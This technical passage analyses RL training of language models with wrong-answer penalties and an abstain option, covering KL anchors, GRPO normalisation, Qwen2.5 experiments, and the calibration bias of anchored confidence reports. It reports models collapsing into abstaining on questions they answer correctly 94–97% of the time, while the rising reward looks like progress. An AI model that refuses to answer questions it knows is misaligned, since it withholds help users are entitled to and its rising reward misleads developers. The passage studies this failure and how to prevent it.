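which is positive when q is above the answering threshold t. If the model answered with probability a0 = σ(v0) before training, the anchored objective for this question is

a·m − β·KL(a‖a0).

### One factor in both slopes

The slope of the expected score in v is σ′(v)m, where σ′(v) = a(1 − a). The factor σ′(v) vanishes as a approaches 0 or 1, because near either end even a large change in v hardly changes a. For the anchor, differentiate with respect to a first:

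d/da KL(a‖a0) = ln(a/(1 − a)) − ln(a0/(1 − a0)) = v − v0.

Multiplying by da/dv = σ′(v) gives

d/dv KL(a‖a0) = σ′(v)(v − v0),

so the slope of the whole objective is

σ′(v)[m − β(v − v0)].

Researchers already knew that the reward slope vanishes in this way when a model chooses between discrete actions. Che and colleagues add that the anchor's slope has the same factor.

The table gives both slopes for the running example (q = 0.3) with λ = 4.5, so that m = −2.85. The slopes are for β = 0.01 and a model that initially answers 88% of the time.

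| Answering probability a | Slope from the reward | Slope from the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.71 | 0.0050 |
| 0.01 | −0.028 | 0.00065 |
| 0.0001 | −0.00029 | 0.000011 |

As a falls, the distance v − v0 grows only logarithmically, while σ′(v) shrinks in proportion to a. The anchor's pull is strongest when the model answers about a third of the time, and it weakens below that rate even though the model is moving further from where it started.

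Abstaining is the right choice at q = 0.3, so the fall in a does no harm on this question. On a question with q = 0.9, the average reward for answering is 0.45. But if a is already 0.0001 there, the reward slope that would raise it is only 0.000045.

### The cost of never answering

A KL anchor might still prevent collapse if never answering cost enough. At a = 0 the KL divergence is

KL(0‖a0) = ln(1/(1 − a0)),

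which is finite for any model that sometimes abstains. It is 2.1 for a model that starts at 88% and only 6.9 for one that starts at 99.9%.

Never answering earns a score of 0. It therefore beats the starting model whenever β times the average KL cost is less than the starting model's average loss, or

β < (average loss of the starting model) / (average of ln(1/(1 − a0))).

Che and colleagues run simulations on a population in which half the questions have q = 0.9 and half have q = 0.2. With λ = 4.5, answering every question loses 1.475 on average. A model that answers 88% of both kinds loses 1.30, so never answering beats it at any β below 1.30/2.12, or 0.61. For another population, fitted to a public leaderboard, Che and colleagues put the limit on β at 0.139 for a model that starts by answering 80% of questions and 0.041 for one that starts at 99.9%. At the usual anchor weights, only the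 models most prone to answering come near the limit.

This comparison shows only that the anchor doesn't rule out total abstention. In the half-and-half population, answering only the questions with q = 0.9 would be better, earning 0.225 per question. Whether training finds that policy depends on how the model chooses between answering and abstaining.

### Three conditions for collapse

Suppose first that every question has its own freely adjustable v. The slope is zero where the bracket is zero, at

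v = v0 + m/β.

The bracket is positive below this value and negative above it, so training moves v towards it from either side. With β = 0.01 and the same 88% start, v moves towards about 47 on a question with q = 0.9 and about −283 on one with q = 0.3. The model correctly learns to answer the first and abstain on the second. It makes the wrong choice only for q between about 0.815 and the threshold of 0.818, where answering loses so little that the anchor outweighs the loss. A smaller β narrows this band. Vanishing slopes alone therefore don't cause collapse, because v initially rises on a question worth answering.

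A real model doesn't have a separate v for each question. Che and colleagues represent the sharing with

v = wφ + b,

where φ is a number between 0 and 1 computed from the question, and w and b are the same for all questions. If most questions lose score when answered, training lowers b, and this lowers v on the good questions too. A large w could keep the good questions apart from the bad ones. But φ is bounded, so the separation can never exceed the size of w, which grows only about as fast as the logarithm of training time.

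Collapse in their analysis requires three conditions, and removing any one prevents it:

- Answering every question loses score on average, which means that the average q is below t.
- The questions share a bounded readout, such as wφ + b.
- Abstention is an action that the model can take during training.

At λ = 1, the first condition seems common among deployed models on hard factual questions. Only three of more than 36 frontier models scored above zero on the AA-Omniscience leaderboard, which scores answers +1, −1 or 0, when it launched in 2025. Che and colleagues take a negative score as a sign that training with this reward would start by moving the model towards collapse. This assumes that a model abstains below a sharp confidence threshold. Scores on questions chosen for difficulty may also be a poor guide to scores on the questions a developer would train on.

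In their simulations at λ = 4.5, the model receives a signal of which kind of question it faces. The best policy answers 3.5% of questions when the signal is weak, 25.9% when it is medium and 46.9% when it is strong. After 10,000 units of training time at β = 0.001, a model that always took its more probable action answered no questions in any of the three cases. Training reports with the Brier score and thresholding them afterwards achieved at least 94% of the best possible utility. With λ = 1, the threshold falls to 0.5, below the average q of 0.55, and neither design collapsed. With an unbounded φ, the model also recovered, by about 10,000 time units.

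### Anchors that keep pulling

Reversing the KL divergence changes what happens near a = 0. The slope of KL(a0‖a) in v is a − a0, which approaches −a0 instead of zero. The anchor then pulls v upwards with a force of about βa0 however rarely the model answers. The reward pushes down with a force of about a|m|, and the two balance near

a = βa0/|m|.

This answering probability is proportional to β. In the running example it is 0.0031, so the model would still answer in about three of every thousand samples. The usual KL direction also has a balance point, but the answering probability there shrinks exponentially as β falls. Che and colleagues give it as about 10⁻¹³ for β = 0.01 in their population, and training would take time exponential in 1/β to reach it. An entropy bonus, which developers sometimes add to keep a model's choices varied, vanishes near a = 0 in the same way as the usual KL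 anchor.

The reverse KL keeps some answers in the training data, so the model can continue to learn from them. It doesn't guarantee good decisions, because a system that takes the more probable action would still abstain at a = 0.0031. Developers normally use the other direction of the KL.

A quadratic penalty on the parameters w and b also keeps pulling. In the simulations, it brought coverage to 23.4% with the medium signal and 46.8% with the strong one, both close to the best policy's coverage, but coverage stayed at zero with the weak signal. Theorists often use such a penalty as a simple substitute for the KL anchor, but here it would hide most of the problem.

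The full KL anchor in language-model training also compares the wording of responses. If the answers have drifted from the starting model's wording and the refusals haven't, abstaining more often lowers the total KL, so this part of the anchor pushes slightly towards abstention.

### A reward curve that looks like progress

The speed of the collapse follows from the same slope. Take one losing question, ignore the anchor and suppose a is already small. Training changes v at a rate of about −|m|a, so a itself changes at a rate of about −|m|a². After training time T this gives

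a ≈ 1/(|m|T), and an average reward of a·m ≈ −1/T.

The size of the penalty cancels out of the reward. A larger λ makes the model answer less often at any given time, but the reward curve looks the same.

For a shared readout, Che and colleagues prove that the average loss lies between constant multiples of 1/(T ln²T) and 1/T over a long stretch of training, under conditions a developer can check from training logs. In simulation, loss times T fell only from 0.71 at T = 100 to 0.51 at T = 1,000, and values of β from 0.0001 to 0.01 gave almost the same curve. A developer would see the reward rise steadily from a negative value towards zero, which looks like improvement, while coverage also falls towards zero.

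The plateau eventually ends. As w grows, a growing share of the few sampled answers are to good questions, and with the medium signal the average reward became positive at about T = 11,500. A system that always took the more probable action didn't start answering again until T was between 30,000 and 50,000.

### When group normalisation erases the penalty

Many developers train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples G responses to a question and gives each an "advantage", its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the model rarely answers, most groups contain only abstentions, and nearly all the rest contain a single answer. Let that answer's reward be r. The group's average is r/G and its standard deviation is |r|√(G − 1)/G, so the answer's advantage is

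(r − r/G) / (|r|√(G − 1)/G) = ±√(G − 1),

with a plus sign for a right answer and a minus sign for a wrong one. The size of r has cancelled. With eight responses per group, a right answer gets 2.65 and a wrong one −2.65, whether the designer set λ to 1 or to 9.

The average push on v is then proportional to 2q − 1, as if λ were 1, and it changes sign at q = 0.5. With a designed penalty of 4.5, the model should abstain on questions with q between 0.5 and 0.818, but training pushes it to answer them. This happens only when answers are rarer than about one per group. When they are more common, normalisation changes the strength of the push but not its sign, and the reward approaches zero like 1/T² instead of 1/T. If each question has its own v, the opposing pushes hold the answering rate near 1/G on questions between the two thresholds, so the group size determines how often the model abstains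 on them.

Groups with no answers give no reward signal. If the model answers once in a thousand samples and each group has eight responses, 99.2% of groups contain no answers. Some training systems discard such groups and sample again, which makes each update larger but uses proportionally more samples. Che and colleagues show that the expected reward-driven change per sampled response stays the same, so the collapse takes the same number of samples with or without discarding.

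These predictions were checked by training only a four-parameter readout on features from a real model, with answers graded in advance. When G rose from 64 to 256, the answering rate at which the behaviour changes moved by a factor of 3.79, compared with a predicted factor of about 4. Below that rate, changing λ did not affect the push.

### The test on Qwen2.5

For the full test, Che and colleagues trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B with three random seeds. They restricted the first token of each response so that it could either begin an answer or end the response as a refusal. This let them read *a* directly from the model's output without sampling. The training questions were the same mostly hard mix as in the report runs, so answering all of them lost points. They didn't divide by the standard deviation, so an erased penalty could not have caused any collapse.

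They tracked 500 held-out questions on which the model was nearly always right. The median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.004–0.008 within ten training steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. To see whether the model had lost the knowledge, they forced it to answer each question 256 times. It was right 94–97% of the time throughout. For 432 to 461 of the questions, depending on the seed, the lower 95% confidence bound on accuracy stayed above the 0.818 threshold at every check.

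A control run removed the reward signal from the low-accuracy questions but kept their KL term and the same random numbers. The median on the 500 questions stayed at 1.000 in all three seeds. Since the good questions' own rewards were unchanged, this is strong evidence that the reward signal from the low-accuracy questions had lowered the median on the good ones through shared parameters.

At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient on a fixed test batch was 0 and the gradient of the KL anchor on the answering decision was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the control run the reward gradient was 108 at the same step. If every sampled response in the collapsed runs was an abstention, all the rewards were equal, which would explain the exact zero.

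One run with the 7-billion-parameter model started differently. When offered the option to abstain, this model answered only 51% of the questions it could answer, compared with 91% without the option. Its median answering probability collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps. It recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943 and ended at 1.0. The mean was only 0.65, so the model still abstained on many questions it could answer. The control run rose from 0.56 to 0.93 in the first ten steps and then to 1.00. The late recovery is consistent with the slow escape the theory predicts, but one seed is weak evidence about the timing.

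The collapse was over within a few steps, so these runs support the mechanism more than the 1/T rate. They cover one family of models and short factual questions, in a mix built to make answering a losing choice. Che and colleagues did not test free-text refusals, which are how models normally refuse and can appear anywhere in the response. Their proof also assumes that answers and refusals use separate parameters. An ordinary language model shares them, so the collapse has been observed in such models but not yet proved.

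### Why TruthRL did not collapse

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the best-known success with this kind of reward, seems to contradict the theory. It used GRPO with rewards of +1, 0 and −1 and a KL weight of 0.001. It trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved web pages, and reported fewer wrong answers without runaway abstention. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the same rewards but adjusted the advantage of each abstention by the estimated loss or gain from answering, and also preserved accuracy.

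Che and colleagues give three replies. First, when λ = 1, the effective penalty equals the designed one, so the erased penalty makes no difference. Second, curated questions or retrieved documents may raise the average q above 0.5, in which case answering everything no longer loses reward. Third, where answering everything does lose reward, the plateau would also appear as a rising average reward, so the rise is not evidence against collapse.

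The published figures allow a partial check. In the table, the CRAG rows come from Wei and colleagues, and the NaturalQuestions rows come from *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which trained baseline models with the same three rewards.

| Model and test questions | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Abstained, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, CRAG with retrieval | 48.8% → 56.6% | 43.5% → 19.4% | 7.7% → 24.0% |
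| Llama3.1-8B, CRAG without retrieval | 40.1% → 38.7% | 44.5% → 16.3% | 15.4% → 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CRAG without retrieval | 30.6% → 24.9% | 48.1% → 8.7% | 21.3% → 66.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B, NaturalQuestions | 38.7% → 34.9% | 55.3% → 11.5% | 6.0% → 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NaturalQuestions | 23.0% → 11.9% | 44.5% → 5.1% | 32.5% → 83.0% |

With retrieval, the starting model already had more right answers than wrong ones, which fits the second reply. Without retrieval, both models started with more wrong answers than right ones, and abstention rose much further. But Qwen2.5-7B answered a third of the CRAG questions and got about three-quarters of those right. That looks more like sensible abstention than collapse, and the reply about the average q doesn't explain it unless the training questions were easier than the test questions. These models may distinguish questions they would get right from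 those they would get wrong better than a bounded readout allows, or training may have stopped too early to show the rest of the decline.

*TIAR* can't settle the question of training time. Pan and colleagues trained for 20 steps on 656 questions, with one seed. That is longer than the 1.5B model took to collapse, but the amount learned per step can differ greatly with another optimiser and mix of questions.

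Gao and colleagues used the same rewards and found in pilot runs that models often collapsed to abstaining on every question. Rewards within a group then no longer varied, so learning stopped. They attribute the collapse to the many groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, where abstaining always gets the higher advantage. Their explanation matches the reward half of the mechanism but doesn't isolate the role of the anchor.

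Wei and colleagues also saw a collapse when they replaced the language model that graded answers with a simple rule. The trained model then answered only 3.6% of questions and got all of them wrong. They attribute this to the rule's crude signal. If the rule marked correct but differently worded answers as wrong, it would also have lowered the average q measured in training, perhaps to the point where answering every question lost score. Forcing the starting model to answer every training question and grading the answers with both methods would show whether this was true under the rule but not under the language model.

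## A quadratic anchor on the report

When the model must report a number on every question, an anchor can act on that number directly. The pull of a quadratic anchor grows in proportion to the distance the report has moved, whereas a KL anchor on the decision to answer or abstain loses its force as the model stops answering. With the Brier score, the part of the expected objective that depends on c is

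−(c − q)² − (β/2)(c − c0)².

### Where the report settles

The slope in c is −2(c − q) − β(c − c0). Setting it to zero and collecting the terms in c gives (2 + β)c = 2q + βc0, so the report settles at

c = (2/(2 + β))·q + (β/(2 + β))·c0 = q + (β/(2 + β))(c0 − q).

Che and colleagues give the second form. The first form is a weighted average of the true probability q and the reference confidence c0. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so the report lies strictly between q and c0 whenever they differ.

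Write c* for this average. Completing the square turns the objective into

−(1 + β/2)(c − c*)² − (β/(2 + β))(c0 − q)².

The last term doesn't contain c, and the first is zero at c* and negative everywhere else, so c* is the only maximum.

The report misses calibration by exactly (β/(2 + β))|c0 − q|. Because 2 + β is larger than 2, the miss is at most (β/2)|c0 − q|, a simpler bound that is nearly exact when β is small. For the running example, with q = 0.3 and c0 = 0.9, the figures are:

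| β | Weight on c0 | Report | Miss | Simple bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.303 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.048 | 0.329 | 0.029 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.300 |

With weights typical of KL anchors (0.001 to 0.05), the report would lie at least 97.5% of the way from c0 to q.

The penalty (β/2)(c − c0)² has the same form as the Brier term, so anchoring is equivalent to adding a second case for every question, with weight β/2 and label c0 instead of the actual outcome. At β = 1, these artificial labels carry a third of the total weight. More training questions don't dilute them, because each new question adds another one, so the error remains however long training lasts.

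A real model uses the same parameters for every question, so it may be unable to produce c* on all of them. The completed square shows that training then minimizes the mean squared error to c*, just as unanchored Brier training minimizes the mean squared error to q.

### A distortion that can be undone

If c0 is the same on every question, the report is a linear function of q with slope 2/(2 + β), and it equals q only when q = c0. At β = 1 and c0 = 0.9, true probabilities from 0 to 1 become reports from 0.3 to 0.967. Sorting the questions by report gives the same order as sorting them by q, so the reports separate right answers from wrong ones as well as q would.

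Solving for q gives

q = c + (β/2)(c − c0).

A report of 0.5 becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.9) = 0.3, the correct value. A developer who doesn't trust the formula can instead fit the line to a set of graded answers. The correction multiplies any other error in c by 1 + β/2, which matters little unless β is large.

The distortion occurs even when the reference model is calibrated. For example, a reference model that is right on 70% of questions and reports 0.7 on all of them is calibrated. With β = 1, the trained model then reports 0.833 on a question with q = 0.9 and 0.567 on one with q = 0.5, so it is underconfident on the first and overconfident on the second. Statisticians found the same problem when averaging forecasts. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) cites a 2004 proof by Hora that a weighted average of two calibrated density forecasts, which spread probability over a continuous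 range, is uncalibrated.

Untrained models come fairly close to having a constant c0. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on general-knowledge, maths and common-misconception questions. Each model's most common number made up between 36% and 68% of its reports, and its three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. For such a model, a single line would undo most of the anchor's effect, but the less common reports would still need a different correction.

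### When the reference confidence is noisy

Variation in c0 does no harm if it follows q in a straight line, since c is then still a straight-line function of q. The trouble comes from variation that has nothing to do with correctness. Apart from the constant factor 2/(2 + β), the anchored report is

q + (β/2)c0,

so any noise in c0 reaches the report at β/2 times its size. If the reference confidence varies by 0.1 for irrelevant reasons, the error after rescaling is 0.05 at β = 1 and 0.0005 at β = 0.01.

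There is evidence that stated confidence does vary in this way. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and state their confidence, then choose in a separate step whether to give that answer to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". Across four models without extended reasoning and two sets of multiple-choice questions, confidence on a labelled scale predicted this later choice better than it predicted correctness. Stated confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 53% to 65% of the time.

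That gap alone proves little, because a model that abstains whenever its confidence is low would also produce it. Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence explained by the answer tokens' probabilities. The remainder still predicted whether the model would commit to an answer, but it predicted correctness barely better than chance. An anchor would carry some of that remainder into the trained report. However, the model stated these confidences in words, and the errors of a computed report may have other causes.

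No correction based on c alone can remove the noise. For example, with β = 1, a question with q = 0.3 and c0 = 0.9 gets a report of 0.5, and so does one with q = c0 = 0.5. If the two kinds are equally common, the best correction changes both reports to 0.4. The corrected report is calibrated, since 40% of the answers are right, but it differs from q by 0.1 on every question.

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, call this kind of loss the grouping loss. They split the expected score into three parts:

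- The calibration loss measures the distance between each report and the share of correct answers among the cases that receive it.
- The grouping loss measures how much q varies among cases with the same report. Under the Brier score it is the variance of q within each such group, which is 0.1² = 0.01 in the example.
- The irreducible loss comes from the uncertainty in the outcomes themselves and would remain even if every report equalled q.

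Adjusting the reports afterwards can remove only the calibration loss. That is enough when c0 is constant, because each report then corresponds to a single value of q and the grouping loss is zero.

Since q is unknown on any one question, Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss by comparing accuracy across subgroups of cases with the same report. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the method to language models. For an anchored report, it is natural to group cases by c0. Among questions with the same c, the formula predicts that accuracy falls by β/2 per unit increase in c0. In the example, accuracy should be 50% where c0 = 0.5 and 30% where c0 = 0.9. If accuracy didn't fall this way, something other than the anchor would be causing the error.

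A developer who still has the reference model and can look up its c0 for each question can apply the inversion formula to each question separately. This requires running two models instead of one, and any error in the trained report remains.

### What the anchor does to decisions

A system that answers when c exceeds the threshold t needs (2q + βc0)/(2 + β) > t, which rearranges to

q > t + (β/2)(t − c0).

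The anchor has the same effect on decisions as adding (β/2)(t − c0) to the threshold t. The system answers too many questions if c0 is above t and too few if c0 is below t. If c0 equals t, the anchor causes no wrong decisions at any β, because c is always on the same side of t as q.

In the running example, the correct decision at t = 0.818 is to abstain. The anchor would reverse that decision only if β exceeded about 12.7, even though the report is already off by 0.2 at β = 1.

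Only questions between the old threshold and the new one receive the wrong decision. With errors costing λ, answering is worth (1 + λ)(q − t) on average, so a wrong decision on a question near t costs little. Let δ be the size of the shift, (β/2)|t − c0|. Two small quantities then multiply:

- Each wrong decision costs at most (1 + λ)δ.
- If the values of q are spread smoothly around t, the share of questions with a wrong decision is roughly proportional to δ.

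The total loss is therefore of order δ², and so of order β². If questions near t have density f, the loss is about (1 + λ)fδ²/2.

The table uses λ = 4.5 and the assumption that q is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Perfect decisions would then earn 0.091 per question.

| β | Answers above, c0 = 0.9 | Loss, c0 = 0.9 | Answers above, c0 = 0.5 | Loss, c0 = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8178 | 0.0000005 | 0.8198 | 0.000007 |
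| 0.1 | 0.814 | 0.00005 | 0.834 | 0.0007 |
| 1 | 0.777 | 0.005 | 0.977 | 0.070 |

Multiplying β by ten multiplies the loss by a hundred. An underconfident reference of 0.5 causes a larger loss here than an overconfident one of 0.9 because 0.5 is further from the threshold. At β = 1, the underconfident reference removes about three-quarters of the value of answering.

The argument fails if the values of q are concentrated near t. At β = 0.1 and c0 = 0.9, suppose every question has a q just above 0.814. The system answers them all when it should answer none, and loses about 0.022 per question, hundreds of times the loss in the table. If the values of q move closer to t as β falls, the loss falls only in proportion to β. Che and colleagues guarantee a loss of order β in general, and of order β² under a margin condition, which requires the share of questions with q within any small distance ε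 of t to be at most a constant times ε. Both rates still hold when c0 varies, as long as the differences between c0 and q stay bounded.

Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, study the same trade-off for classifiers that estimate a probability and compare it with one half. If the share of cases within ε of the threshold is at most a constant times ε to the power r, and every estimate is within δ of the true probability, their argument gives a loss of order δ to the power 1 + r. The margin condition of Che and colleagues is the case r = 1, and r = 0 places no restriction on the cases near the threshold. If no question lies near t, a small enough anchor causes no loss.

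If c0 is constant and the developer knows its value, they can avoid the loss by comparing c with (2t + βc0)/(2 + β) instead of t. This threshold gives the right decision on every question. At β = 1 and c0 = 0.9, it means answering when the report exceeds 0.845.

### An anchor on the parameters

In their simulations, Che and colleagues anchor the parameters that produce the report, not the report itself, with the penalty

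(β/2)‖θ − θ0‖²,

where θ lists the parameters, θ0 their starting values, and ‖θ − θ0‖² adds up the squared changes. They use it because a computed report has no distribution for the usual KL anchor to act on. Their report has four parameters:

c = κ0 + (κ1 − κ0)φ, with φ = σ(ws + a).

Here s is a signal that the model receives about the question, and w and a turn it into a feature φ between 0 and 1. The report is κ0 when φ is 0 and κ1 when φ is 1.

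The parameter penalty also moves the report away from q by an amount of order β if the readout can match q exactly. The expected score has zero gradient at the calibrated parameters, so a small penalty shifts the optimum until the score's gradient balances the penalty's. This shift is roughly the penalty's gradient divided by the score's curvature.

The mathematics is simplest when φ is frozen and only κ0 and κ1 can change. The expected Brier reward is then a quadratic function of the two, curving downwards in every direction as long as φ varies between questions. Let k be its curvature in the flattest direction. Che and colleagues prove that:

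- Training converges to the same optimum from any starting point, and the remaining distance shrinks at least as fast as e^(−(k + β)T) with training time T.
- The optimum lies within (β/k) times the starting distance of the best unanchored parameters.

In their model, k is 0.55, and training comes within 0.001 of the optimum by about T = 11. For a starting distance of 0.5 and β = 0.001, the second result shows that the anchor's effect is at most 0.0009.

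The same β has different effects under the two quadratic anchors. An anchor on the report leaves the fraction β/(2 + β) of the original gap in every direction. With φ frozen, the parameter penalty leaves β/(k + β) in the flattest direction. It leaves at least β/(2 + β) in every other direction, because the curvature never exceeds 2. With k = 0.55 and β = 0.1, the report anchor leaves 0.048 of the gap and the parameter penalty leaves up to 0.154.

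When w and a can also change, the problem is no longer a simple quadratic. Che and colleagues prove that a nearby anchored optimum exists and attracts parameters that start close to it, but they show only in simulation that training reaches it from an overconfident start.

### Report training against answer-or-abstain training

That simulation uses the population in which half the questions have a 0.9 chance of a right answer and half have a 0.2 chance. The model's only input is the signal s, which is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and mean μ for the 0.9 questions and −μ for the 0.2 questions. The weak, medium and strong signals have μ = 0.5, 1 and 2. Given s, the true probability is 0.2 + 0.7σ(2μs), which the four-parameter report can match exactly. The reports start between 0.70 and 0.95.

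Che and colleagues train for 10,000 time units with λ = 4.5 and β = 0.001. In the table, utility is the average score per question, and coverage is the share of questions answered.

| Signal | Best utility | Best coverage | Utility, answer-or-abstain training | Utility, report training | Coverage, report training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0 | 0.005 | 3.4% |
| Medium | 0.074 | 25.9% | 0 | 0.074 | 24.6% |
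| Strong | 0.199 | 46.9% | 0 | 0.194 | 44.2% |

Answer-or-abstain training earns nothing because the model has stopped answering. Report training comes close to the optimum for every signal.

The largest shortfall is with the strong signal. A coverage of 44.2% means that the system answers only when q is above about 0.87, instead of 0.818. A quadratic anchor on the report can't explain this, since at β = 0.001 it would move the threshold by less than 0.0001. The parameter penalty might explain it, because w has to reach 4 to match q under the strong signal, and near that value the score's curvature in w is only about 0.00025, a quarter of β. The penalty could then hold w well below 4 and leave the report too flat. The guarantee of an order-β error would be of little use at this β, because it applies only when β is small compared with the curvature. An unfinished training run would produce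 a similar result. Coverage is almost 6% below the best possible figure, but utility is less than 3% below because the additional unanswered questions lie just above the threshold.

The comparison also gives the two designs different anchors, a KL anchor for answering or abstaining and a parameter penalty for the report. When Che and colleagues used the parameter penalty for both, the answer-or-abstain design kept answering with the medium and strong signals. Its utility rose to 0.073 with the medium signal, level with report training, and to 0.199 with the strong signal, slightly better than report training. Che and colleagues defend the different anchors by arguing that developers do use the KL anchor for actions and that a computed report can't have one. The table is therefore a fair comparison of the two designs as developers would train them, but most of the gap comes from the KL anchor's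 failure on the abstention decision.

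## A Bernoulli KL anchor on the report

The Bernoulli KL divergence can replace the quadratic penalty as the anchor on the report. With the Brier score, the part of the expected objective that depends on c is then

−(c − q)² − β·KL(c‖c0).

### Where the slopes balance

The slope of KL(c‖c0) in c is logit c − logit c0, by the same differentiation as for an answering probability. At the best report this slope, multiplied by β, equals the slope of the Brier score:

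2(q − c) = β(logit c − logit c0).

Dividing by β and rearranging gives

logit c = logit c0 + (2/β)(q − c).

On the logit scale, the report therefore moves away from the reference by 2/β times its remaining error. In the running example (q = 0.3, c0 = 0.9) with β = 0.1, the report settles at 0.425, so its remaining error is 0.125. Its logit moves from 2.20 to −0.30, a distance of 2.50, which is 20 times the remaining error.

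For an answer-or-abstain choice with its own logit, the corresponding equation was v = v0 + m/β. Its right-hand side is known in advance because the average reward for answering doesn't depend on how often the model answers. But the Brier score's push on a report shrinks as the report c approaches q, so c appears on both sides of the report's equation.

Solving for q is easy:

q = c + (β/2)(logit c − logit c0).

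As with the quadratic anchor, a developer who knows β and c0 can recover the true probability from the trained report. The correction multiplies any small error in c by about 1 + β/(2c(1 − c)). At β = 0.01, that factor is 1.02 for a report of 0.5 and about 6 for a report of 0.999, so the correction is unreliable for reports near 0 or 1.

### Why there is no formula for c

Taking exponentials of both sides of the logit equation gives

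c/(1 − c) = (c0/(1 − c0)) · e^((2/β)(q − c)).

The unknown c appears both in a ratio and in an exponent. The best-known equation of this type is we^w = x, whose solution is called the Lambert W function because no ordinary formula expresses it. Bronstein, Corless and colleagues (2008) give a short proof of this in *Algebraic properties of the Lambert W function from a result of Rosenlicht*, using a proposition from Rosenlicht's *On the explicit solvability of certain transcendental equations* (1969). Neither paper treats the equation for c, but the same argument shows that c has no such formula either.

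The proposition concerns two functions y and z of a variable, here q, where y = e^z and each is an algebraic function of the other once q is known. If both can be built from q and constants with a finite number of algebraic operations, exponentials and integrals (which also covers logarithms and trigonometric functions), then y and z are algebraic functions of q. Rosenlicht also points out that two algebraic functions related by y = e^z must both be constant.

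Now hold β and c0 fixed and let

y = c/(1 − c) and z = logit c0 + (2/β)(q − c).

The balance condition is y = e^z. Either y or z determines c by simple algebra, and so determines the other. If c had a formula of the kind described, y and z would both be constant. But if y is constant, then c is constant, and z changes whenever q does. This is a contradiction, so c has no formula of that kind.

A less familiar function does solve the equation. Mező and Baricz (2014), in *On the generalization of the Lambert W function*, define the r-Lambert function W_r as the inverse of xe^x + rx. Substituting the anchored report into one of their theorems gives

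c = (β/2) · W_r(2r/β), with r = (c0/(1 − c0)) · e^(2q/β).

Mező and Baricz show that W_r can have up to three real branches, depending on r. Here r and 2r/β are both positive, and xe^x + rx is negative for every negative x, so W_r has only one real value at 2r/β.

The expression isn't very useful for computation. In the running example, r is about 10²⁷ at β = 0.01. With q = 0.9 and β = 0.001, it includes the factor e^1800, which is too large for a standard floating-point number. Solving the balance condition numerically is simpler and avoids the problem.

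### Exactly one solution, between q and c0

Following Che and colleagues, write the slope of the whole objective as

h(c) = 2(q − c) − β(logit c − logit c0).

The derivative of h is −2 − β/(c(1 − c)), which is negative for every c between 0 and 1. Since h goes to plus infinity as c approaches 0 and to minus infinity as c approaches 1, it crosses zero exactly once, at the objective's only maximum.

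As with the quadratic anchor, this maximum lies strictly between q and c0 when the two differ, because h has opposite signs at the two points:

h(q) = β(logit c0 − logit q) and h(c0) = 2(q − c0).

The argument holds only if the reference report c0 lies strictly between 0 and 1. If c0 = 1, KL(c‖1) is infinite for every c below 1, so no Brier penalty can outweigh it at any positive β.

That case is plausible for confidence stated in words, since Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 on most of Dai and Wang's questions. A developer who used such figures as c0 would have to clip them first, and the clipping threshold would affect the trained report.

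### The bound on the error

The balance condition gives the error directly:

|c − q| = (β/2)|logit c0 − logit c| ≤ (β/2)|logit c0 − logit q|.

The inequality holds because c lies between q and c0, so logit c is closer to logit c0 than logit q is. Che and colleagues state the bound with the largest such logit distance over all questions, so it holds for every question.

They checked the bound numerically at β = 0.01, in the simulated population where q ranges from 0.2 to 0.9 and the starting reports range from 0.70 to 0.95. The largest error was 0.0108 (1.08β), compared with a bound of 0.022 (2.2β).

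The ranges may explain why the two figures differ by a factor of two. Solving the balance condition for q = 0.2 and c0 = 0.70, the lowest value in each range, gives an error of 1.08β, which matches the published maximum. The bound for that pair is 1.12β, only slightly larger. Pairing q = 0.2 with the highest starting report, 0.95, gives a bound of 2.2β, but those two values needn't occur on the same question. Leaving out the factor of one half for the first pair would also give 2.2β, and the published figures don't show which calculation was used. The bound holds either way, and for small β it is much closer to the error on individual questions than the comparison implies.

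### Solving the running example

Because h falls steadily and changes sign between q and c0, bisection will find the solution. Each step evaluates h at the midpoint of the current interval and keeps the upper half if h is positive there, or the lower half if it is negative. The table shows the steps for β = 0.1.

| Step | Interval | Midpoint | h at midpoint | Half to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.421 | lower |
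| 2 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.45 | −0.060 | lower |
| 3 | 0.3 to 0.45 | 0.375 | 0.121 | upper |
| 4 | 0.375 to 0.45 | 0.4125 | 0.030 | upper |
| 5 | 0.4125 to 0.45 | 0.4313 | −0.015 | lower |
| 6 | 0.4125 to 0.4313 | 0.4219 | 0.007 | upper |
| 7 | 0.4219 to 0.4313 | 0.4266 | −0.004 | lower |
| 8 | 0.4219 to 0.4266 | 0.4242 | 0.002 | upper |

After eight steps the solution lies between 0.4242 and 0.4266, and a few more give 0.4250. Each step halves the interval, so ten steps are enough for an accuracy of 0.001 and twenty for 0.000001. *Fully Implicit Online Learning* (2018) uses the same method for training updates that have no closed form, and notes that the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the interval's initial length to the desired accuracy.

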